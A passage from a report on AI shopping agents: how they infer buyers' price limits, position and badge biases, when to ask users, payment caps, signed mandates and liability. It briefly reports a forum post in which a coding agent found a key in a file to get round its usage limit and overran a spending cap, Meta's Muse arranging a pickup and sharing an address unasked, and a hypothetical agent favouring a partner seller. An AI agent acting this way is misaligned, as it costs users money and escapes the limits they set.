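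Alavi and Nozari call this form of leakage role coherence. An agent shopping as a graduate student might ask whether a better pair of headphones is worth another $40, while one shopping as an audiophile asks about driver impedance and doesn't object to a price of $399.99. A seller can tell the two apart even though neither states a limit or disobeys an instruction.

Removing the personal details barely changed the slope, so an agent can't hide what kind of customer it represents just by leaving out the customer's job. But the edits were incomplete, and one buyer's opening line still asked for something "reasonably priced" and "nothing too fancy", which is a strong hint about money no matter who says it.

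### Whose limit the seller learns

The seller's estimates were often inaccurate despite the slope of 1.00. On average they were about $34 too high, and only 58% came within 25% of the intended figure. For the $50 profile, only 5 of the 60 estimates were that close.

The dollar level of the estimates also seems to have come largely from the shop's prices. When the researchers removed dollar amounts and some common budget phrases from the conversations, the estimator still ranked the six profiles correctly based on how the agents shopped, but it put the student at $161 and the audiophile at $1,390. The same profiles might well have produced different estimates in a shop whose best pair cost $150.

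A more basic problem is that the estimator had no real person's limit to find. The secret budgets existed only in the buying agents' instructions. For the profiles, Alavi and Nozari decided that the student would pay $50 and the audiophile $500. Those are reasonable guesses, but real graduate students vary a great deal, and some save up for good headphones.

The researchers' own checks show that a buyer's profile is only loosely linked to the buyer's limit. They wrote three different profiles for a $300 buyer. The estimates averaged $386 for a music enthusiast, $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. Alavi and Nozari say the last figure was high because the profile suggested a $500 buyer. If so, the $300 label was just one opinion about what an audio engineer would pay.

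One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also played every part. It simulated how a student would shop, then identified the shopper as a student from the conversation. Two copies of a model can share a stereotype, so they can agree closely and both be wrong about the customer. Alavi and Nozari argue on theoretical grounds that other models would behave similarly, but they did not test any.

The experiment shows that a profile reveals what the model assumes about a buyer. To test whether it reveals the buyer's actual limit, researchers would need to recruit real people, ask them to describe themselves to an agent, and measure their limits separately with a procedure such as Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM).

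The leak could harm Joan even if it produces a wrong estimate of her limit. Suppose she is a consultant who keeps losing headphones on planes and would never pay more than $60. A seller who takes her for a $260 customer may show her only expensive pairs or refuse a discount. If she is instead a student who would pay $250 and the estimate is too low, the seller has less reason to overcharge her, but her own agent may never show her anything over $90. The experiment did not measure these effects, because the selling agent was told to be honest, could offer at most 10% off, and never saw the estimate.

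Alavi and Nozari conclude that no instruction to the agent can stop this kind of leakage, but their evidence doesn't show this, because they never gave an agent both a profile and an instruction to conceal it. They suggest putting an intermediary between buyer and seller that turns the profile into a generic request. For Joan, it might ask for "over-ear headphones with noise cancellation and 30 hours of battery" without mentioning her job. Her agent could then compare the answers with her profile in private, but it would lose some of the useful advice a salesperson gives a customer who explains what she needs.

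### Choosing for a typical person

An agent with neither a history nor a description of the shopper must rely on general assumptions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured those assumptions in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first released in August 2025. They told agents that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked them to pick what would suit a typical person. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomized the positions and varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

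The three main models often differed in their estimates of what a typical person wants. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products, and overall they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers.

They also responded strongly to where a product appeared on the page, which tells Joan nothing about its quality. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would spend $150 of her money on headphones in the top row about as readily as $75 on the same pair in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, moving from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of about 17%. An "Overall Pick" badge, which might indicate quality, offset an increase of between 65% and 138%, depending on the model.

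Telling the agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also appeared when the agents received a plain list of products with no page layout, so the way they read a screen was not the only cause.

These models are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently, which is itself a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's unstated assumptions. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Joan could make the same vague request two months in a row and get different headphones at a different price, even though nothing about her or the shop had changed.

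By contrast, the newest models in the study almost never failed when the instructions included a budget and only one product met it. Stating a budget seems to prevent some of these failures, but an agent told to stay under $150 can still be swayed by position when it chooses among the pairs that cost less.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products on a mock shopping site and asked 30 people to make the same kind of choice. A better rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a lower price made them 9.4 points more likely. For OpenAI's o3, the increases were 77.6 and 15.2 points. GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, picked whichever product it saw first almost every time.

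Short sales messages such as "This product is a best seller!" also influenced many of the agents more than they influenced people. When two products had the same price and rating, adding such a message to one made GPT-4o 62 points more likely to choose it. The effect on people was about 10 points, but the products they chose between still differed in price and rating.

Averaging may explain part of the gap between agents and people. If half of the 30 people always buy the cheaper product and the other half distrust low prices, their average response to price will be close to zero even though each of them cares about it. A model that answers the same kind of question hundreds of times is more like one person with firm habits. That consistency matters for delegation, because if millions of shoppers use the same model without stating their preferences, they all get its habits in place of their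 own.

The agents also responded to small price differences much as they did to large ones. Inferring a buyer's limit means judging how much more is too much, and an agent that responds mostly to which of two prices is lower has little basis for that judgement.

Vague instructions produced a similar all-or-nothing response. When Cherep and colleagues added that the user was "on a tight budget", the agents chose mainly on price and gave much less weight to other qualities. If Joan says this, she may mean that she would like to stay under $100. An agent that interprets it as "always buy the cheapest" will choose a poor pair at $55 over a very good one at $60.

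### Where inference saves effort

An agent may still need to guess, because some preferences would take far too long to state in full. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on several items at once, and the value of one item can depend on which others the bidder gets. Joan might pay $250 for a tablet and $20 for a stylus on its own, but $330 for the two together. With six items there are 63 possible combinations, and few people would answer 63 questions about price.

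Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested proxies that use a language model to estimate the value of bundles they have not asked the bidder about. An older type of proxy learns only from direct answers, such as what a particular bundle is worth or whether the bidder would prefer a different one at the current prices. The best of the new proxies begins with an open question about what the bidder wants.

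The researchers measured efficiency, the total value the bidders got from the items as a share of the highest total possible. The older proxy needed ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. A proxy that made inferences needed four, and the one that also asked an open question needed two.

Even so, Huang and colleagues had their proxies report only 75% of each inferred value, because an overestimate could make a bidder pay more than the bundle was worth to her. If the proxy guesses that Joan would pay $200, it reports $150. If the guess is right, she loses the bundle at any price between $150 and $200, even though she would have paid it. The cut may also be too small. If a shopping agent had guessed $88 for a buyer whose limit was $50, a 25% cut would still leave $66.

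The most careful design starts with guesses. After ten rounds, it switches to the older method of asking and shrinks the remaining guesses by 5% each round until they no longer matter. It produces quick results early on and exact values in the end, but the older proxy reached exact values about ten exchanges sooner.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit when students choose university courses. In the existing system, students fill in a form that many get partly wrong. The researchers added one paragraph in the student's own words and had a language model use it to answer questions about which of two timetables the student would prefer. This raised the value of the courses students received by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when students answered 20 such questions themselves.

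Both studies used simulated people, which makes the task easier. In the auctions, GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the 27 bidders. In the course study, a language model wrote each student's paragraph from a complete table of that student's values. Real students may forget to mention that they can't stand early mornings, and real bidders may contradict themselves.

The course study also avoids the hardest part of inferring a price limit, which is getting the dollar amount right. To choose between timetables, a model needs only to get the differences between them right. If it overrates every timetable by the same amount, the student still gets the best one. If an agent overrates every pair of headphones by $50, it will still pick the pair Joan likes most, but it may pay $50 too much. The experiment with the headphone profiles had the same problem. Without prices in the conversation,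 the estimator got the order right but the dollar values wrong. It may therefore be better for an agent to infer which features Joan cares about and ask her what they are worth to her.

### Shopping tests with hidden preferences

Several shopping benchmarks from 2026 leave some of the shopper's requirements out of the request. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models found a suitable product in 51.8% of tasks on average when at most one requirement was implicit. Their accuracy fell to 36.1% with two implicit requirements and 27.2% with three or more. The number of implicit requirements predicted difficulty much better than the total number of requirements did.

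The models averaged 45.9% on the 33 tasks that involved matching a budget, a little above their 40% average on all 662. With so few budget tasks, the difference could easily be chance. Each task is also graded pass or fail as a whole, so it is hard to tell from the scores whether an agent misjudged the shopper's limit by $5 or by $100.

*RealWorldShop* (2026) distinguishes between hard, soft and negotiable budgets. The agent sees only part of the shopper's profile and has to work out the rest in conversation. If Joan has a hard budget of $150, her account holds no more than that. If the budget is soft, she prefers to stay below $150, and if it is negotiable, she might go higher for something better. An agent can infer the right number and still be wrong about which kind of budget it is.

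Other tests limit or penalize questions, so the agent has to decide whether each one is worth asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions and warns the agent that the shopper may have an unstated price limit, which still counts towards the agent's score. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), each question uses up some of the shopper's patience, and a purchase the shopper refuses uses up twice as much.

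### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose an agent has found headphones at $160 and knows only that Joan's limit is between $100 and $200, with every value equally likely. It can buy, decline or ask.

If the agent buys without asking, she pays $160 for something worth $150 to her on average, so her expected loss is $10. If it declines, she gains nothing. If it asks, there is a 40% chance that her limit is above $160. Her limit averages $180 in those cases, so the agent buys and she gains $20 on average. Otherwise it declines. Asking is therefore worth 0.4 × $20 = $8, minus the value she places on not being interrupted.

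If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from a to b and the price is p, buying without asking is worth (a + b)/2 − p on average. Asking is worth (b − p)²/(2(b − a)) on average. This is the chance that the limit exceeds the price, (b − p)/(b − a), times the average gain when it does, (b − p)/2.

| Price | Buy without asking | Ask first | What asking adds to the better of buying and declining |
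|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $30 | $32 | $2 |
| $140 | $10 | $18 | $8 |
| $150 | $0 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| $160 | −$10 | $8 | $8 |
| $180 | −$30 | $2 | $2 |

At $120 the agent should probably buy without asking. There is a one-in-five chance that this is too much for Joan, but if so, it is only $10 too much on average. At $180 the agent should probably decline without asking. If she values an undisturbed minute at $5, it should ask when the price is between about $132 and $168. That is close to the $130 to $165 range where she was unsure earlier.

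A question can add at most an eighth of the width of the range, or $12.50 here. For a cable that Joan values at between $10 and $20, the maximum is $1.25, so the agent should hardly ever disturb her about cables.

The agent also needs to ask the right question. "Would you pay $160 for these?" is enough to settle the decision, and Joan doesn't have to work out whether her limit is $130 or $135. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, tested this with simulated negotiations. Some agents asked the questions that would most reduce their uncertainty about the user, and others asked only questions likely to improve the final deal. The second kind did better at every penalty per question that the researchers tried. They also beat agents that asked nothing, as long as the penalty was less than about 6% of the best possible result.

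If the headphones cost $170, asking Joan "Is your limit above $150?" halves the agent's uncertainty about her limit. But if she says yes, her limit could still be below $170, so the agent has to guess whether to buy. That question is worth $2.50 on average, while "Would you pay $170?" is worth $4.50.

If she can return the headphones, the agent can also find out by buying them and seeing whether she keeps them. *Beyond Oracle Communication* assumes that a refused purchase is twice as annoying as a question, so buying is better than asking if she is more likely than not to accept. The agent should therefore buy at $120, where there is an 80% chance that she will accept, and ask at $160, where the chance is only 40%. Real returns can be much more trouble than the paper assumes, particularly when the seller is a stranger.

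How much a question burdens a buyer also depends on what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who must divide their attention among several tasks. An agent can keep working while it waits for a reply, and if it searches further on its own, the person is free to help with another task. If the seller will hold the $160 offer until the evening, Joan's agent can keep looking and may find a pair at $115, which would make the question unnecessary.

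*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that an answer can lead to a useful next question even if it doesn't help much by itself. For example, asking Joan "Was the $250 pair for you?" doesn't settle whether to pay $160 today. But if she says it was a present, the agent can discard its best evidence that she likes expensive headphones, and it can judge much better whether to ask a second question before paying $160.

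### Why an overconfident agent asks too rarely

These calculations require an accurate measure of the agent's uncertainty. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) shows why this matters, using an agent that negotiates for a user and has a rough estimate of how much she would like each possible deal. The agent can ask her about any deal, with a penalty for each question, and must ask about a deal before accepting it.

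They give each deal an index, z, which is the solution to

∫ (x − z) dF(x) = c, taken over values of x above z.

Here x is the deal's possible worth to the user, F describes the agent's beliefs about x, and c is the cost of asking. The index z is the guaranteed result at which asking just breaks even. If the agent already has something better than z, it should not ask. Otherwise, it should ask about the deal with the highest index first. The rule comes from a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman about opening boxes with unknown prizes, and it is optimal if the agent's beliefs are right.

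In their example, an agent is buying software for a user, Alice. One offer could be worth anything to her on a scale from 0 to 1, and another is worth between 0.4 and 0.6. Both are worth 0.5 on average, and asking her a question subtracts 0.2 from the value she gets. The index is about 0.37 for the first offer and 0.30 for the second. It is better to ask about the first because Alice might value it at 0.9, and the agent could then accept it at once. If she values it too low, she can fall back on something else.

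Now suppose that walking away is worth 0.35 to her. (Baarslag and Gerding use 0.2.) The agent should then ask about the first offer, since 0.37 is more than 0.35, but not about the second. An overconfident agent that believes the first offer is also worth between 0.4 and 0.6 will walk away without asking about either. Its estimate of the average is correct, so its only mistake is being too sure.

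For Joan, the effect is larger because her agent can buy without asking. Her limit could be anywhere from $100 to $200, but suppose the agent infers from her profile that it must be between $145 and $155. The agent then declines at $160 and buys at $140, and calculates that asking her would be worth nothing in either case because it puts the chance that she would disagree at zero. Under the true range, asking would have been worth $8 each time, since there is a 40% chance that the agent's decision is wrong and a wrong decision costs her $20 on average.

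Estimates for the three $300 profiles ranged from $290 to $480, which suggests roughly how wide an agent's range should be when it has only a description. An agent that reads "audio engineer" and settles on a single figure ignores the uncertainty. So does one that infers a limit of exactly $100 from a purchase at $80 and a refusal at $120.

Neither study by Baarslag and his co-authors tested agents with badly overconfident beliefs. In the experiments with Gerding, the simulated users' preferences followed the probabilities that the agent assumed. In the experiments with Kaisers, the agent started out treating every possible value as equally likely, and the simulated user answered every question truthfully. Baarslag and Kaisers acknowledge that their rule is optimal only with respect to the agent's beliefs. The argument that overconfidence reduces asking therefore follows from the mathematics,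 and neither study measured how often this happens with AI shoppers.

An agent that rarely asks also has few chances to discover it is overconfident. If it turns down $160 headphones that Joan would have loved, she never hears about them and can't correct it. She can complain about a bad purchase, so its guesses about her limit may drift too low over time. It could guard against this by occasionally asking even when it calculates that it doesn't need to, and by widening its estimated range if her answers often fall outside it.

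The $8 figure also depends on Joan already having a limit to report. *Beyond expert users* (2026) recommends that agents offer examples and explanations along with their questions, to help users who haven't yet formed a preference. Joan's agent could simply mention the shop's price when it asks her about the $160 pair.

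## What deployed systems ask of users and what enforces it

The designers of a shopping service usually decide whether Joan types her price limit into a box or writes it in a sentence, and what the software does when a price reaches that limit. Because these choices vary, a figure that is safe to give one service can lead to a bad purchase on another.

### Maximum bids and target prices

eBay's automatic bidding, Google's price tracking and Amazon's Auto Buy each ask for a single price.

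| | eBay automatic bidding | Google price tracking | Amazon Auto Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure the user enters | maximum bid | target price (optional) | target price |
| What the service does with it | bids up to it | sends a notification when the price falls to it, and may offer to buy | orders the item when the price falls to it |
| Shipping and tax | shipping is extra, and the help page doesn't mention tax | both are extra | Amazon's descriptions don't say |
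| How long it stands | until the auction ends | until the user stops tracking | up to six months |
| Approval of the purchase | none, because a bid is binding | always | none, but the user has 24 hours to cancel |

eBay's figure is a limit, while Google's is a trigger. Google explains on its help page about agentic checkout, the feature that buys a tracked product for the user, that tracking looks only at the item's own price. When that price falls to the target, Joan gets a notification, with an estimated total that includes shipping and tax. She reviews the details and taps a button if she wants to buy. If the price then goes above the total she confirmed, the purchase fails. The confirmed total is therefore her real limit, and she doesn't have to name it until she has an offer to judge.

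Google has several names for the first figure. The help page calls it a "desired price" and a "target price", while Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* promises a notification when the price "falls within your budget". Joan hopes to pay $110, would pay $150 and has $300, so she could reasonably enter any of the three. On Google, she should err on the high side, because entering $110 means she will never hear about a pair at $125, while the only drawback of entering $300 is a few notifications about pairs she doesn't want.

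On Amazon, setting the price limit too high can cost a buyer money. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested Auto Buy, the user typed a request, ticked a box to confirm the price terms and had nothing more to approve. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, Amazon checks the price every 30 minutes and charges the customer's default card.

If the target covers only the item's price, as Google's does, an 8% sales tax raises Joan's cost for a $150 pair to $162. She would have to enter $138.88 to keep the total within $150. One of Modern Retail's sample requests, to buy headphones "when they're 30% off", is riskier still, because her limit then depends on the seller's reference price. If that is a list price of $249, Amazon would buy at $174.30.

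Even $138.88 may be too high a target, because Auto Buy orders at the first price that meets it. If the headphones drop to $138 a week before a big sale, Auto Buy orders them, even though the sale might have cut the price to $110. As with two auctions in a row, the chance of a cheaper pair later lowers the most Joan should pay today. Amazon now shows customers up to a year of price history, which can help her judge how long to wait.

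Amazon stores these targets and also sells many products itself, so its customers have to trust it not to use the targets when it sets prices.

A target price can also stay active after the buyer no longer wants the item at that price. Suppose Joan sets one in May, and in August her local shop cuts its price to $130 or a friend gives her the headphones. Auto Buy can still order a pair for $138 in October.

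A shopper who wants one item but likes three models might set Amazon's Auto Buy on all three to catch whichever drops to her price first. If all three drop the same morning, she gets all three. *Amazon Auto Buy feature*, a shopper's post on the deals site Slickdeals, says Amazon allows only one active request per item. That limit prevents a second order for the same model, but not orders for substitutes.

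Another Amazon feature, Scheduled Actions, can guard against some unnecessary purchases. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks it to add a sunscreen to her cart if the price drops to $10 and she hasn't bought it in the last two months. The second condition is about whether she needs more, and the sunscreen stays in the cart until she checks out.

### Agents that stop at the checkout

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are general agents that take requests in ordinary language. Joan can write "up to $150", "around $150" or nothing about price. Both companies rely on her to approve each purchase.

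Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pay through a digital wallet that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet became available to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers in November, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agents became available to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

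Meta announced its agent, Muse, in *Introducing Muse* (2026) in September and brought it to Britain in November. Muse can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app. But according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

With both agents, the amount Joan approves is what counts, and it applies to a single purchase. If the approval screen shows the shop's full charge, she will see that a "$150" pair comes to $170 with tax and $8 postage. The shop should supply that figure directly, in case the agent misreports it.

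Asking the buyer to approve a purchase doesn't help with products the agent never shows her. If the agent treats "around $150" as a strict limit, it will discard an excellent product at $155 before she can see it.

It also makes the agent slower, because an agent that has to wait for Joan's fingerprint can't buy the last discounted pair at three in the morning while she sleeps. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, though its shopping plans have changed before. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its Instant Checkout feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it.

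### What can stop a payment

Suppose Joan lets an agent spend up to $150 in total on headphones without asking her again, and it tries to buy a pair for $170. What happens next depends on where her limit is stored.

If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, the model has to read the figure, work out the full price and stop if it is over the limit. Recent models almost always stayed within a plainly stated limit in simulations. But if the model makes a mistake, the shop still receives a valid card and charges the $170.

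A cap on the payment itself adds a check outside the model:

1. Joan sets a cap of $150 with her wallet or card issuer.
2. The agent gets a payment token, which is a substitute for her card number that works only under certain conditions.
3. The agent gives the shop the token, and the shop requests $170.
4. The issuer's software compares $170 with $150 and declines the payment.

In the last step, ordinary code compares two numbers. This works even if the agent forgot the limit or a seller talked it into a higher price. ChatGPT Wallet also uses tokens to hide card details from agents, but its main protection against an unwanted purchase is the security check that Joan must complete each time.

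Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, can store more of Joan's instructions outside the model. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three digitally signed contracts called mandates:

1. An intent mandate sets the rules for the purchase, such as the top price, the timing and the features of the item. Joan can authorise it in advance.
2. A cart mandate records what the shop is about to sell her.
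3. A payment mandate records her authorisation of the payment.

In the article's example, a user asks an agent to buy a certain model of running shoes "the moment they go on sale". The agent asks for the top price, size and colour, so the user has to state an explicit limit before the agent can act alone.

If someone changed Joan's $150 to $200 after she signed, the change would be detectable because the signature would no longer match. But the signature doesn't block payments, so somebody, such as the payment processor, has to compare the cart with the intent mandate and reject the $170 charge. If nobody does so until Joan complains, the mandate is useful evidence but hasn't prevented the overcharge. *Agents of Commerce* emphasises this use in disputes, where the processor can consult the record to see who is accountable.

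Whoever checks the limit has to see it, and a seller who sees it could take advantage of it when haggling. It would be safer to show the limit only to the payment processor, or to make the seller commit to a price before seeing it.

PPC Land's *Google's universal cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* reports that version 0.2 of AP2, released in May 2026, added purchases with no human present. Google planned to bring the protocol to its own products over the following months, starting with its personal agent, Gemini Spark. In March, Mastercard had introduced a compatible system, Verifiable Intent, to help establish whether a purchase matched what the consumer had authorised. heise online's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) noted that the field lacked mature standards. When ChatGPT Wallet launched six months later, it still required approval for every purchase.

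A cap also protects Joan only on the payment route it covers. If an agent holds a token capped at $150 but can also log in to a shop that has Joan's ordinary card on file, it can pay $170 there. Muse appears to have several payment routes, since *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an analysis of Muse's code found three checkout modes.

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes what may be a similar case. A user was running ten coding agents on a subscription. When one reached its usage limit, it found a key in a file and used it to reach a service that charges for each request. The July bill came to $812.47, although the account had a spending limit of $600. This is one user's unverified report, and it concerns computing rather than shopping. But if it is accurate, the agent got around the usage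 limit by switching to another way of paying, and the spending limit did not cap the bill.

### What a $500 cap allows

Suppose Joan sets a cap of $500 and asks for a camera. The cap stops a charge of $501, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying $480 for a camera worth $300 to her. She loses $180 even though the payment is under the cap. The issuer can't catch this mistake because it knows only her cap.

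A cap on each purchase also does not limit the total. Two purchases of $300 both pass, though together they cost $600. Auto Buy has the same gap, because each target applies to one item. According to the Slickdeals post, a customer can have up to 200 active requests. If Joan had 20 requests at $100 each, a big sale could trigger them all and cost her $2,000 in a day without any order exceeding its target.

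FluxaPay, a service that handles payments by AI agents, describes in *Spend Limit (per agent)* a monthly cap on each agent's total spending. Any payment beyond the cap needs the user's explicit approval. With a limit of $500, the second $300 purchase would need Joan's approval.

This cap has gaps too. The count restarts on the first of each month, so an agent could spend $500 on 31 October and another $500 the next day. The limit is separate for each agent, so two agents with $500 each can spend $1,000 between them. Setting the limit to zero turns the cap off, so someone who enters zero to stop an agent from spending anything would remove the cap instead.

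Users can't tell from a price cap whether the agent chose the best offer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the benefit of the person they represent.

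Companies that run shopping assistants already have some commercial interests of this kind. Techlicious points out that Alexa for Shopping, the Amazon assistant that includes Auto Buy, puts sponsored products among its recommendations. Amazon says they will appear only where relevant, but a relevant product can still cost more than an equally good alternative.

### Reported mistakes

Riedl and Desai cite a 2025 case that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported from his own experience. A shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A cap on the price of the eggs alone might have allowed much of that charge, because part of it was fees.

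Other well-known mistakes involve agents that were selling. Riedl and Desai also mention an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In September 2026 Muse handled a Facebook Marketplace listing for Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

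Sood wrote that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported Robb's explanation that a standing message setting had let Muse arrange the pickup. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, so this case has better support than most.

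Robb was selling, but his experience shows a gap that affects buyers too. Meta's approval step comes at checkout, and people who meet to exchange a keyboard for cash don't go through checkout. If Joan let an agent reply to private sellers, it might agree to pay $170 before she had approved anything.

Of these cases, only the egg purchase involves a shopper's own agent spending too much. The duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's experiment is a documented wrong purchase, but it happened in a test market among colleagues. These incidents show that such failures are possible, but there are too few to estimate how often they happen.

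Collecting more complaints may not help much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from its user's expectations. In 13% of the failures, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 4.2% it had done something consequential without asking. Many of the posts came from coding communities, so these percentages are weak evidence about shopping.

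The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Only 36 could describe a specific failure without prompting, but many more recognised failures when they read examples. The number of Reddit complaints about a type of failure was unrelated to the number of surveyed users who had experienced it. The users also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. A purchase that is within Joan's limit but costs $40 more than necessary is also hard to notice, so we should expect few reports of such purchases even if they are common.

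The companies could give much better answers because they have records of the targets people enter, the orders that follow, and the cancellations. Those records would also show what limits people set when real money is at stake. If a survey asked people what limits they would set, their answers might not match what they do, as with other hypothetical questions about money.

### Who bears the loss

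If Joan sent a man to buy headphones for at most $150 and he paid $170, a court would first ask what authority he had. His actual authority covers what she told him to do and, as Riedl and Desai explain, whatever he reasonably understands the task to require. In their example, an agent may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. If he chooses a $95 courier over the $75 post because the post has been unreliable, he is probably within his authority. If he spends $150, he exceeds his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

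An AI agent has no money of its own and can't be sued, so if it overspends, the loss falls on the buyer, the shop or the company that provides the agent.

The shop would probably rely on the doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind someone to an agent's unauthorised deal if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Joan told her agent about the $150 limit in private, but she gave it access to her shop account and saved card. The shop received what looked like a normal order and had no reason to suspect a limit. If the shop had received a signed mandate with a $150 limit, it could hardly argue that a $170 order seemed authorised.

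These rules were made for human agents, and Riedl and Desai caution that software is not equivalent to a human agent. A court might instead treat the software as a tool that Joan chose to use. The result would probably be much the same for a shop that did not know her limit.

Joan can't escape the contract just because a program placed the order. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither law specifies when a purchase that broke a user's instructions is attributable to that user.

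The uniform act lets people undo some mistakes. If Joan types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct the error, she may be able to cancel. But the rule concerns a person's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't clearly cover an error by Joan's own agent.

Joan's credit card gives her limited protection. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A shop or bank could argue that an agent with Joan's login had apparent authority, and that she benefited if she kept the headphones. OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, but Joan would find it hard to dispute a total she had approved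 with her fingerprint.

If an agent's provider misled a buyer about what the agent would do, she might have a claim against that company under contract or consumer law. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reported that regulators were flagging risks to consumers before the British launch, but those warnings don't settle who pays for a mistake.

Hardly anyone would go to court over $20. Joan would try to cancel the order or return the headphones, so the shop's return policy may matter more to her than the law of agency. In the March 2026 version of its help page, Google told users who had received the wrong item to contact Google, but by June it was telling them to contact the merchant. Joan can cancel an Auto Buy order within 24 hours if she sees the notification in time. A private seller who took cash for the headphones at his front door may refuse to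 take them back.
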